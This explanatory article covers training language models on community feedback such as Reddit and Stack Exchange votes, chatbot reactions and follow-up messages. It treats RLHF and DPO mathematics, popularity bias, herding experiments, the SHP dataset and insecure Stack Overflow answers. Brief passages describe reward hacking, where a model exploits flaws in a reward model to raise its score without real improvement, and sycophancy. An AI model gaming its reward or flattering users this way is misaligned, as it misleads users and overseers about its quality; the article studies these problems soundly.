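# Community feedback as alignment supervision for language models

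## How community feedback becomes a training signal

Community feedback is the judgement people pass on text while using a forum, platform or chatbot, without being hired to label data. For example, a reader upvotes an answer on Reddit, a moderator deletes a post, or a user tells a chatbot that it has the date wrong. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, need some kind of human judgement because their training begins with predicting the next word across a vast body of text, which isn't enough to make them good assistants. In an account of its early work on this problem, OpenAI explained that a model trained to predict what a person would say might make up facts when it is unsure.

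Alignment means getting a model to do what people want, and developers have mostly relied on paid annotators for the judgements this requires. Unpaid judgements from a community might replace some of these, in quantities no annotation budget could cover. Whether they can depends first on how developers use judgements to train a model.

### From a judgement to a trained model

Community feedback usually becomes a training signal through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to score well on a measure built from human judgements. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used RLHF to teach models to summarise Reddit posts. The training started from a model that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries, then followed three steps.

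The first step is to collect comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, which yields a preference pair. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that this works so well because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The label is only relative, so one answer is marked as better even when both are wrong.

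From many such pairs the developers train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the assumption that usually underlies this step, the Bradley-Terry model. Every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

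$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores split the choices evenly. A lead of one point wins 73% of them, and a lead of three points wins 95%. Only the gap counts, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. To fit the reward model, developers adjust it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

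$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the person preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A pair adds about 0.05 to this loss if the reward model scores the preferred response three points higher than the other, and about 3 if it scores the preferred response three points lower.

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that there is one scale and that everyone's choices are noisy readings of it, which matters a good deal for community data. If 60% of a forum prefers answer A to answer B, the formula gives A a lead of 0.4 points, whether the split comes from careless voting or from two camps with firm and opposite views.

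The last step is the reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scored well. If developers maximise the score alone, the language model may exploit the reward model's mistakes, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. They therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the starting point:

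$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The model in training gives the response probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, and the model it started from gives it $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The logarithm of the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, averaged over the trained model's own responses, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the term is called the KL penalty. Developers choose its weight, $\beta$. A response that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses 2.3$\beta$ points. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where the scores are meaningful.

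Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The large model's score, treated as the true score, rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept climbing. A KL penalty made the true score level off sooner but did not raise the true score reachable at a given distance from the starting model, so its effect was much like stopping the training early. The paper cautions that this result might depend on the particular settings used. This evidence suggests that the penalty limits how far a model can follow a flawed signal but does not correct the signal.

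Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets to the same place without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result: the best possible model under the penalised objective gives each response its old probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every response to a given prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences, so that term cancels, and what remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on preference pairs:

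$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each DPO update makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, and the update is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. DPO is simpler than RLHF and takes less compute, but it needs the same preference pairs, so any flaws in them still affect the trained model.

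### Who gives community feedback, and what it records

The mathematics is the same whoever made the comparison. Community feedback changes who judges, what they are looking at, and how much work it takes to turn their action into a training example.

On Reddit, a comment's score is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset turns these scores into preference pairs. According to its documentation, comments posted early get more votes because more people see them, and a visible high score attracts further votes. An upvote shows that a reader approved of a text but not why, and the reason could be accuracy, wit or loyalty.

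Both moderators and ordinary members influence whether a post is accepted or removed. Posts that fit the community's expectations stay up and draw replies, while those that don't are ignored, pushed down the page or deleted. The resulting record shows what a community tolerates, which is a weaker signal than what it admires. Gerard and Volkova (2026), who train models on this kind of record in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, stress that acceptance is neither endorsement nor consent, and that it reflects the values of those most able or willing to take part.

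Reaction buttons under a chatbot's reply let the person who asked the question rate the answer. Some products offer a thumbs up and a thumbs down; Meta's chatbot also offers a heart, called the Love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such signals as sparse, binary and occasionally adversarial. They also lack a comparison, because the user reacts to one response without seeing an alternative. To work without comparisons, developers can train a reward model to predict the probability of a reaction, or use algorithms designed for labels on single responses. Lambert gives Kahneman-Tversky Optimization as an example of such an algorithm.

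Follow-up messages carry more information than a button press, because the user often says what went wrong. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) named this unsolicited response "naturally occurring feedback" and sorted it into five types: the user repeats or rephrases the request, points out an error and corrects it, points out an error without correcting it, asks for a clarification that the answer should have contained, or expresses approval. Users write these messages to get a better answer, not to grade the model, so a person or, more likely, another language model has to separate the feedback from ordinary follow-up questions afterwards.

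Cross-group ratings come from people whose past ratings show that they tend to disagree. Community Notes, the system through which users of X write and rate fact-checks, ranks notes higher when people on both sides of such a divide approve of them, an approach known as bridging. A note that one side strongly approves of and the other rejects ranks low, however many people are on the first side.

Forum votes and moderation also differ from buttons and follow-up messages because they apply to text written by people rather than by a model. Lambert reports that preference data works best when it concerns the output of the model in training or a closely related one, because each family of models has its own phrasing patterns and typical mistakes. By that standard, a chatbot's users are better placed to provide preference data than a forum's voters, even where the voters know more.

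### The case for using it

Proponents first point to how much feedback users already provide. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) describes conversations with users as some of the most abundant data that language models produce, and notes that developers typically discard them. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* that annotated datasets "scale with labeling budgets rather than with actual usage". They used a language model to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, and it labeled about 27% as renewed attempts that carried some feedback on the previous answer. Even if the classification was rough, a quarter of the messages is a lot of material.

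Paying people to produce feedback is also expensive. For its summarisation work, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors on hourly pay, wrote instructions for them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and held individual video calls with them. The resulting public dataset has about 65,000 comparisons. Lambert estimates that a serious effort to collect human data costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and he considers a contract of about $500,000 small. He adds that buyers should expect to discard a good part of the early batches. Community feedback doesn't require paying annotators, but it still takes work to prepare. Jin and colleagues found that the conversations were useful only after filtering for quality.

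The argument about real users challenges the usual method more because, if correct, it means that paid annotation measures the wrong thing. Annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and they judge answers to questions they never asked, about problems they don't have. On this view, RLHF optimises what Han and colleagues call proxy preferences, and a company that wants to know what its users value should look at the users themselves. People's needs also shift as models improve, and a dataset collected two years ago cannot reflect those changes.

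Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labellers closely because labellers in earlier work had approved of summaries that the researchers found poor. After the extra training, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with one another. A developer can't train a chatbot's users this way, or correct them when they reward flattery. Paid annotators have weaknesses too. Lambert lists a preference for length and for certain kinds of formatting, and also sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. But with hired annotators, someone can at least measure these weaknesses and try to correct them.

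The argument from reach concerns communities that could never commission annotation. Gerard and Volkova point out that a medical forum, a peer-support group and an academic discussion board may want quite different answers to the same question about weight loss. Most online communities have no money or staff to write down their norms and pay people to apply them. Where the subject is sensitive, letting outsiders decide what is appropriate risks misrepresenting or harming the community. Its members' behaviour may then be the only record of its norms. This argument seems the hardest to answer, because the alternative for such groups is usually a model aligned to somebody else's norms.

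### Two meanings of "scalable"

Community feedback is scalable in the sense that there is plenty of it and more arrives every day. Safety researchers instead call supervision scalable if it stays reliable when the work becomes hard for people to judge. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. One proposed method is debate, in which models argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides between them.

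An older definition, from Amodei and colleagues in 2016, falls somewhere in between. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) restates it as the problem of making effective use of limited human oversight. Community feedback directly addresses this problem because it makes human judgement less scarce. It doesn't obviously help with the version in Bowman and colleagues' paper, where the problem is the judgement itself. There is also no established solution to borrow, since *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

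Adding voters does little to improve ratings on hard questions, because averaging reduces only the errors that voters don't share. Suppose each voter's rating of an answer is its true quality, plus a personal error with a standard deviation of 1, plus an error that all the voters share. Averaging over 100 voters reduces the standard deviation of the personal errors to 0.1, and averaging over 10,000 reduces it to 0.01, but the shared error doesn't change. If a legal answer sounds authoritative but rests on a repealed statute, a thousand lay readers will make the same mistake about it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for work that lacks clear criteria for success and that humans judge with systematic errors. It argues that human approval does not indicate correctness on such tasks. Training on approval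 also makes matters worse, because the errors that survive are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

### When the signal parts from the goal

The shared error deserves a symbol. Let $q$ be the quality that developers want and let $b$ be everything else that systematically moves the feedback. The signal is then

$$r = q + b$$

For votes, much of $b$ is popularity bias, the part of a vote count or reaction rate that comes from exposure, timing, herding or entertainment. The term comes from research on recommender systems, where *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) found no single agreed definition. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested herding in *Social influence bias* by randomly manipulating ratings on a news site, and found that positive influence made further positive ratings 32% more likely. Sinan Aral told MIT News that, outside an experiment, it is hard to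 tell whether high ratings reflect quality or herding. Still, according to *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (2017), some reliance on what others chose can raise the average quality of what people find when looking for good items takes effort, but too much makes early chance advantages persist.

Reward misspecification is the broader term. It covers any training signal that differs from what its designers want, so that scoring higher on it can mean doing worse. Whether it does mean that depends on how $b$ behaves. Let $q$ and $b$ both be normally distributed with mean zero. The expected quality of a response with a given score is then

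$$E[q \mid r] = \frac{\text{Var}(q) + \text{Cov}(q,b)}{\text{Var}(q) + \text{Var}(b) + 2\,\text{Cov}(q,b)} \times r$$

Gao and colleagues give the formula for the case where the two parts are independent, so the covariance is zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the same coefficient with a covariance included, for selection at increasingly high scores. In the example that follows, a response scores 2 units above average on $r$, and the standard deviation of $q$ stays at 1 throughout.

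| Standard deviation of b | Covariance of q and b | Coefficient | Expected q when r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

When quality and bias are equally variable, half of the apparent gain is real. If the spread of the bias doubles, only a fifth is real. Selecting for $r$ still helps in both cases, and a developer with enough data might accept the smaller gain. In the bottom row, however, selecting for $r$ lowers quality, because bias is high where quality is low. This could describe a forum where careful answers are long and arrive late, while quick jokes get the votes. A response that scores 2 units above average there has an expected quality half a unit below average, and stronger selection lowers expected quality further.

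That reversal requires fairly special conditions. The covariance has to be negative and larger in size than the variance of quality, which can only happen if the bias varies more than the quality does. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume the opposite in their result on normal variables, and under that assumption raising the measure always raises the goal. They also consider a discrepancy with a heavy tail, which means that extreme values are fairly common. If those extremes go together with low quality, selecting for ever higher scores drives the expected goal down to its minimum. Posts that go viral for reasons unrelated to merit could produce such a tail.

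The model also leaves out the way training changes the responses being selected from. A reward model learns from one population of responses and then steers a language model towards another. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) stresses that good predictions on the old population don't guarantee good predictions on the new one. Reward hacking arises when the language model learns to produce responses that exploit a flaw in the measured reward, raising it without the improvement it was meant to measure. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), which also splits the reward into a true and a spurious part, constructs a small example in which the reward looks predictive during training but RLHF still lowers the rate of acceptable answers.

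Some errors are harmless, and a few even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that scoring mediocre responses lower than they deserve can speed up learning, because it makes the model less likely to get stuck producing them. The size of $b$ alone therefore doesn't show whether it does harm. High accuracy at predicting votes doesn't show this either, because a reward model that predicted a forum's votes perfectly would have learned $q + b$. Finding out how much of that is $q$ requires measuring quality independently of the votes.

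## Votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange as preference labels

Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) so that developers could train reward models on Reddit votes. It contains about 385,000 preference pairs. Each pair consists of a Reddit question, two comments replying to it, and a label showing which comment voters preferred. People wrote all the comments, whereas a model wrote the responses in HH-RLHF, a comparable dataset from Anthropic.

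The pairs come from 18 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums). Stanford's documentation lists four selection criteria: at least 100,000 subscribers, users who post to ask something, voters who value helpful answers, and answers that rest on more than personal experience. r/AskEngineers supplies the most pairs, about 63,000, and r/AskSocialScience the fewest, about 3,000. Two cooking forums make up a quarter of the data, while r/legaladvice makes up 6% and the medical forum r/AskDocs 2%.

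SHP includes only text posts from before 2023 with a score of at least 10. Both comments in a pair need a score of at least 2, which means at least one upvote. The dataset excludes comments by moderators, deleted accounts and the person who asked the question. Ethayarajh and colleagues began with the 1,000 highest-scoring posts in each subreddit and used Reddit's search function to find similar ones, so SHP mostly covers popular threads. They took at most 50 comments from a post, but 50 comments can still form 1,225 pairs. The same comment therefore appears in many pairs, so the 385,000 pairs in the dataset are not all separate judgements.

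The minimum score keeps answers that voters rejected out of the dataset, even as the losing half of a pair. A reward model trained on SHP therefore learns to tell a liked answer from a better-liked one, but learns little about recognising bad ones. The documentation advises against using SHP to reduce harmful output because the dataset leaves out the toxic content that a model would need to learn from.

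### The timing rule

SHP includes a pair of comments only if the higher-scored one was not posted before the other, because earlier comments get more readers.

Suppose 1,000 readers see an early comment and 5% upvote it, giving it 50 votes. A later comment reaches 200 readers and 15% upvote it, giving it 30. Readers were three times as likely to upvote the later comment, but it has the lower score. The timing rule excludes this pair because the comment with more votes is also the earlier one.

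The reasoning behind the rule fits in one line. Let $n_E$ and $n_L$ be the numbers of readers who see the earlier and the later comment, and $p_E$ and $p_L$ the shares of them who upvote. If the later comment has more votes, then

$$n_L\,p_L > n_E\,p_E \quad\text{and so}\quad \frac{p_L}{p_E} > \frac{n_E}{n_L}$$

If the earlier comment had at least as many readers as the later one, the right-hand side is at least 1, so the later comment must have the higher approval rate. The table adds two more invented pairs to the example.

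| Earlier comment | Later comment | Better-liked comment | Timing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 readers, 5%, 50 votes | 200 readers, 15%, 30 votes | Later | Discards the pair |
| 1,000 readers, 5%, 50 votes | 200 readers, 30%, 60 votes | Later | Keeps it, with the right label |
| 300 readers, 10%, 30 votes | 2,000 readers, 4%, 80 votes | Earlier | Keeps it, with the wrong label |

The top row shows a drawback of the rule, which discards a misleading pair but doesn't recover the correct one. To enter the dataset as the winner, the later comment would have needed more than 50 votes from 200 readers, an approval rate above 25%, or more than five times its rival's.

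The bottom row shows how the rule can fail. The rule assumes that an earlier comment always has at least as many readers as a later one, but Reddit's sorting can break that assumption. Glenski and Weninger (2016) explain in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* that Reddit by default orders comments by their ratio of upvotes to downvotes and displays only the top 200, though a popular post may draw thousands. A late comment that gets a few quick upvotes can rise to the top just as the thread becomes popular, while an earlier, better comment remains hidden.

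### What SteamSHP learned

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained two reward models, both named SteamSHP, on SHP and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The larger has 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and picks the preferred response in 72.8% of test pairs. The smaller has 780 million and picks it in 72.0%. Guessing would give 50%. The larger model is nearly four times the size but less than one percentage point more accurate, which may mean that the remaining errors come more from the votes than from the models.

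Accuracy varies between forums. When Gerard and Volkova ran the larger model on seven subreddits, it agreed with the voters on 65% of pairs from r/AskBaking and 80% from r/AskSocialScience. These figures show that votes follow patterns a model can detect in the text, but not what those patterns are. They could reflect many things besides helpfulness that the timing rule doesn't control for.

Humour is an obvious one. If a joke is posted after a careful answer and outscores it, the pair passes every filter. Choosing forums where people come for help should make this less common, but nothing in the procedure checks for it. SHP also doesn't limit differences in length. In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) built a similar Reddit dataset to train models conditioned on a subreddit's name. They dropped any pair in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other,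 which still allows a four-sentence answer to be paired with a twenty-sentence one.

An author's reputation probably affects votes less on Reddit than elsewhere. Glenski and Weninger found that more than 99.9% of comments replied to someone the commenter had never replied to before. Few voters are therefore likely to upvote someone because they recognize the name. Stack Overflow differs because it awards its members reputation points.

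The timing rule also introduces its own distortion. Apart from ties in posting time, the preferred comment in SHP is always the later one, so any trait typical of late comments is correlated with winning. If voters don't care about length, but late comments tend to be longer because their writers took more time, the winners in the dataset will still be longer on average, and the reward model will learn to favour length. The rule also counts against quick remarks, because a one-liner posted in the first minute can appear only as a loser or in a tie in posting time. That may be a welcome correction on a forum full of early jokes, but some of SteamSHP's accuracy could come from recognising late comments, which wouldn't help it judge a chatbot's answers.

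### Experiments on herding

The randomised experiment by Muchnik and colleagues also measured how long herding lasts, using 101,281 comments over five months on a news site that works much like Reddit. The researchers gave randomly chosen comments an artificial upvote or downvote and compared their later ratings with those of untouched comments. The effect of an early upvote lasted beyond the next viewer, and final ratings were 25% higher on average.

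Downvotes, by contrast, prompted both more downvotes and corrective upvotes, which cancelled out in the long run. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a co-author's summary, Taylor (2013) asks whether the artificial votes changed people's opinions or only changed who voted. The researchers could follow the same users over time and found little sign that an upvote attracted a more positive set of voters, so part of the effect was a change in how people judged the comment. Comparing comments with equally large audiences wouldn't remove this part of the effect from SHP.

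Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit from September 2013 to January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked a new post or comment, randomly gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, and recorded its score four days later. They sampled 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments.

| Experiment | What received the vote | Effect of one upvote on the average final score | Effect of one downvote |
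|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues | Comments on a news site | +25% | No lasting effect |
| Glenski and Weninger | Reddit posts | +11% | −5% |
| Glenski and Weninger | Reddit comments | No significant change | −37% |

SHP's pairs consist of comments, so the bottom row is the closest match. There, one early downvote lowered scores far more than one early upvote raised them. Glenski and Weninger suspect that the cut-off at 200 comments is the cause, since a single downvote in a busy thread may push a comment out of view. The news site in the other experiment listed comments by age, not popularity, so a vote couldn't change a comment's position. Much of what looks like herding on Reddit may therefore be an effect of exposure again. The averages also call for some caution because a few enormous scores dominate them. Most Reddit comments never got a vote, and rank-based tests found that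 the scores of upvoted comments shifted somewhat, even though their average did not.

Herding also seems to depend on the subject. MIT News reported positive herding in the politics, business, and culture and society categories, but not in IT, economics, fun or general news. SHP's engineering and physics forums look more like the IT category than the politics one, so herding may be less of a problem there. The risk may be higher for r/ChangeMyView, where people argue over contested opinions and which contributes about 42,000 pairs.

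Experiments with a single artificial vote can't show how much a whole ranking would change if the voting were rerun from the start. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested this with music. In two experiments, 14,341 people, most recruited from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download those they liked. In each experiment, about 1,400 people couldn't see other people's choices. The rest entered one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads.

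The choices of the people who saw no counts served as the measure of quality, meaning what this audience liked when uninfluenced by others. In all eight worlds, the gap between popular and unpopular songs was wider than in this group, and the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. Both effects grew in the second experiment, which sorted the songs by popularity instead of placing them at random on the screen. Sorting by popularity is closer to how Reddit arranges its comments. Salganik and colleagues still found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

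A follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed some of them the songs' popularity in reverse order, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Over time, the false popularity became real for most songs.

The music experiments suggest that votes are fairly reliable for labeling a preference pair when one answer is excellent and the other is terrible. SHP, however, requires both comments to have attracted upvotes on a popular post, so many of its pairs probably contain answers of middling quality, whose order could have been reversed.

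### Checking votes against security

In the music market, quality was measured by the taste of the same audience. Votes can be tested more strictly against computer security, a standard that doesn't depend on the voters. This test also bears directly on preference data because Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, the successor to SHP, adds votes from Stack Exchange, the family of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. SHP-2 has 4.8 million pairs from 70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites.

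Voting on Stack Overflow is more restricted than on Reddit. Members need 15 reputation points to upvote and 125 to downvote, and they earn most of their points from upvotes on their own posts. The person who asked a question can also mark one answer as accepted. Because of these rules and because its members are programmers, Stack Overflow's votes seem more likely than those of most forums to track correctness.

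Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, collected answers containing Java code for tasks such as encrypting data or connecting safely to a server. They focused on code that appeared more than once in nearly identical form and labelled it by hand against published criteria. For example, code that accepts any server certificate counts as insecure because it lets an attacker pose as the server. They labelled 644 of the 1,429 answers (45%) insecure and the rest secure.

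The insecure answers had an average score of 14 and the secure ones an average of 5, but a test comparing the ranks of all the scores found no difference between the groups (p = 0.97). A small number of very popular insecure answers must therefore account for the gap in averages. Insecure code scored significantly higher in only one of five categories, random-number generation, which held about 2% of the answers. Across all the answers, votes probably carried almost no information about security.

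Other signs of approval were no better at identifying secure answers. Askers had accepted 38% of the secure answers and 37% of the insecure ones. Users who wrote secure answers had higher reputation, but the difference was negligible in size, and 34% of the 208 answers by users with at least 20,000 reputation points were insecure.

Chen and colleagues offer an explanation that fits the most common mistake, which is to switch off the certificate check when a connection fails with a certificate error. The code is short and the program then runs, so people upvote it. The largest group of insecure answers contained 32 copies of roughly this advice. Askers had accepted 13 of them, only one warned against using the code in production, and 25 had no hint of the problem even in the comments. Voters judged whether the code removed the error, but they could not see its security in the same way.

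Age also explains part of the pattern. Many early answers relied on methods that researchers broke a few years later, and those answers kept their votes after the advice became insecure. MD5, a method for computing digital fingerprints, appeared in more new answers in 2014 than in any other year, two years after attackers had exploited its weakness. Stack Overflow answers also change after researchers have collected them. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (2025) examines this problem for security research. The 45% figure describes answers posted between 2008 and 2017 and may not hold for the site today.

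This case is limited evidence about preference pairs, because Chen and colleagues compared answers across different questions, while SHP compares two answers to the same question. A secure answer may usually score higher than an insecure one to the same question. But in one thread that Chen and colleagues describe, the asker accepted an answer in 2011 that used an outdated encryption method, and a secure alternative appeared only in 2013, after several commenters had pointed out the flaw.

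### How far corrections help

Defenders of vote data can reply that most of these problems affect close contests, and that lucky timing hardly matters when one answer has ten times the score of another. The evidence partly supports them. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a model on r/AskCulinary using only pairs in which the winner had at least twice the loser's score, with no more than five pairs from any post. Despite having less data, the model became more accurate on test pairs with score ratios below 3.5 and was not noticeably less accurate on the rest. Gerard and Volkova's measure of acceptance density, computed without using votes, also matched voters' preferences more often when the ratio was large.

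A threshold of 2 should also screen out herding of the size found in the experiments. If two comments would otherwise have equal scores, a 25% boost to one would produce a ratio of 1.25, and a 37% cut to one would instead produce a ratio of 1.6. But those are the average effects of a single vote. In a real thread, every early vote can influence later ones, and in the music market, social influence widened the gaps between songs. A large ratio is therefore evidence of both strong agreement and strong herding.

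Ratios also don't reflect how many people voted. If nobody downvotes, scores of 4 and 2 mean three upvotes and one, because every comment starts at 1. If readers like both comments equally and are equally likely to see them, each of the four votes is equally likely to go to either comment, and a given comment will get at least three of them 31% of the time. Scores of 300 and 200 have a ratio of only 1.5, but under the same assumptions a split that lopsided would occur less than once in 100,000 times. A ratio threshold of 2 therefore keeps the first pair and discards the second, which is much stronger evidence of a preference. Also requiring a minimum number of votes would fix this, but it would mean relying even more on popular threads.

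Exposure weighting corrects for unequal exposure more directly, by dividing each comment's votes by its number of readers. In the example with 50 and 30 votes, this gives approval rates of 5% and 15%, which ranks the later comment first and keeps a pair that the timing rule discards. SHP records scores and posting times but not views, so a developer would have to estimate each comment's readership from its posting time and likely position on the page. The estimate has to be fairly accurate, because if the later comment had 600 readers instead of 200, its approval rate was also 5% and the two comments are tied. Approval rates are also imprecise when few people saw a comment. Three upvotes from ten readers give a rate of 30%, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

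A simpler option is to use only comments posted within a few minutes of each other, which probably had similar audiences. SHP records the time gap for each pair, so developers can filter by it. But to remove the skew towards late winners, they would have to go back to the original threads and restore the pairs that the earlier comment won.

Platforms could prevent some of the bias before anyone votes. Glenski and Weninger describe research by Lerman and Hogg in which showing posts in random order gave the least biased ratings, while sorting by popularity made the outcomes inconsistent. But random order also shows readers a lot of dull material. Glenski and Weninger also cite Wu and Huberman, who found that opinions became more polarised or more neutral when people could see earlier ratings. Hiding scores for a while would make votes more independent, but it can't remove the bias from the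 existing archives that datasets like SHP draw on.

Labels can remain hard to predict even after several corrections. Kumar and colleagues applied the timing rule, a minimum ratio of 2, a cap of five pairs per thread and their limit on length differences to more than a million pairs. Reward models without the subreddit as an input still reached only 63% to 66% accuracy. The dataset includes political forums, chosen because their members disagree, so the low accuracy may reflect real differences in values more than noise.

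Exposure accounts for part of the insecure answers' lead in score on Stack Overflow. Threads with insecure answers had about twice as many views as threads with secure ones, and dividing average scores by average views reduces the ratio of insecure to secure scores from 2.8 to about 1.4. The adjustment is crude because the site counts views of the whole thread and a few very high scores drive the averages. Even a perfect adjustment would only measure the share of readers who approved of an answer, and most of those readers had no way to see that the code was unsafe.

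## Whether one community's votes fit another community

Developers who train on forum votes usually want a model for people who never visit those forums, so the votes are useful only if those people share the voters' preferences. They probably share some of them, since readers almost everywhere prefer a correct and complete answer to a muddled one. But communities also want different things, and a dataset that pools their votes mixes the shared preferences with those specific to each community.

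### Forum votes as a first stage of training

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic first trained reward models on cheap public data, then on a small, expensive dataset. They called this first stage preference model pretraining. The public data consisted of 5.8 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments from about 50 subreddits they considered high-quality, and 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages. In each Wikipedia pair, the better passage was the version left after an editor undid suspected vandalism.

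The team then fine-tuned the models on seven other tasks: choosing the better of two summaries, picking the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and five kinds of ethical judgement. With only 500 pairs from the new task, pretraining clearly raised the average accuracy of models with more than about a billion parameters, but didn't help smaller ones. The gain was smaller with 5,000 pairs. Askell and colleagues present learning curves rather than a single figure for how much data pretraining saves, and for their largest model most of the benefit came with fewer than about 10,000 pairs. Each of the three pretraining sources helped on a variety of tasks, even those whose subject matter had little in common with the source.

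A forum's exact ranking of answers seems to have transferred worst to new tasks. Askell and colleagues got better results when they converted each ranked pair into two simpler examples, one teaching the model that the label "good" fits the preferred text better than "bad" does, and one teaching it that "bad" fits the other text better. This raised accuracy on the new tasks by an average of 5 percentage points at 500 pairs and 2 points at 5,000. Their explanation is that a model trained on a full ranking has to unlearn some of it when the next task orders things differently.

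In one experiment, models learned a scrambled version of an arbitrary order of 676 meaningless symbols, and then the original order. The more scrambled the first version was, the more slowly the models learned the second. Beyond a certain point, they would have done better without pretraining on the scrambled version. By analogy, votes from a community with sufficiently different tastes could be worse than no votes.

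Training on preferences alone also transferred poorly. Preference training worked only when the models also learned to imitate the preferred text, perhaps because models trained on pairs alone pick up trivial cues such as length.

### From one forum to another

Fine-tuning on the new task can make up for poor earlier training, so these results don't show how well forum votes predict other people's judgements without it. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested that. The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, trained separate copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, and another copy on Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model judged correctly on three outside tests, where guessing would score about 50%.

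| Source of the votes | Choices of Chatbot Arena users | Answers with a checkable solution | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 |
| Its mathematics board only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 |

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. Votes on mathematics predicted Arena users' preferences as well as votes from all of Stack Exchange did, which is good evidence that voters in very different settings reward some of the same things. Reddit's votes predicted those preferences barely better than guessing. Reddit users may have different tastes, but their votes may also be noisier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving between communities.

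Wang and colleagues then trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. More data made the models steadily better at spotting planted errors and irrelevant answers, and the largest model also improved on questions with a definite solution. More data didn't help on tests of subjective preference, including the Arena choices. This was partly because the models relied less on length as training went on, while some of the subjective tests favoured longer and more elaborate answers. Adjusting for style revealed an advantage for larger models but still no gain from more data. The part of a vote that transfers to other communities seems to be mostly about whether an answer is right and to the point.

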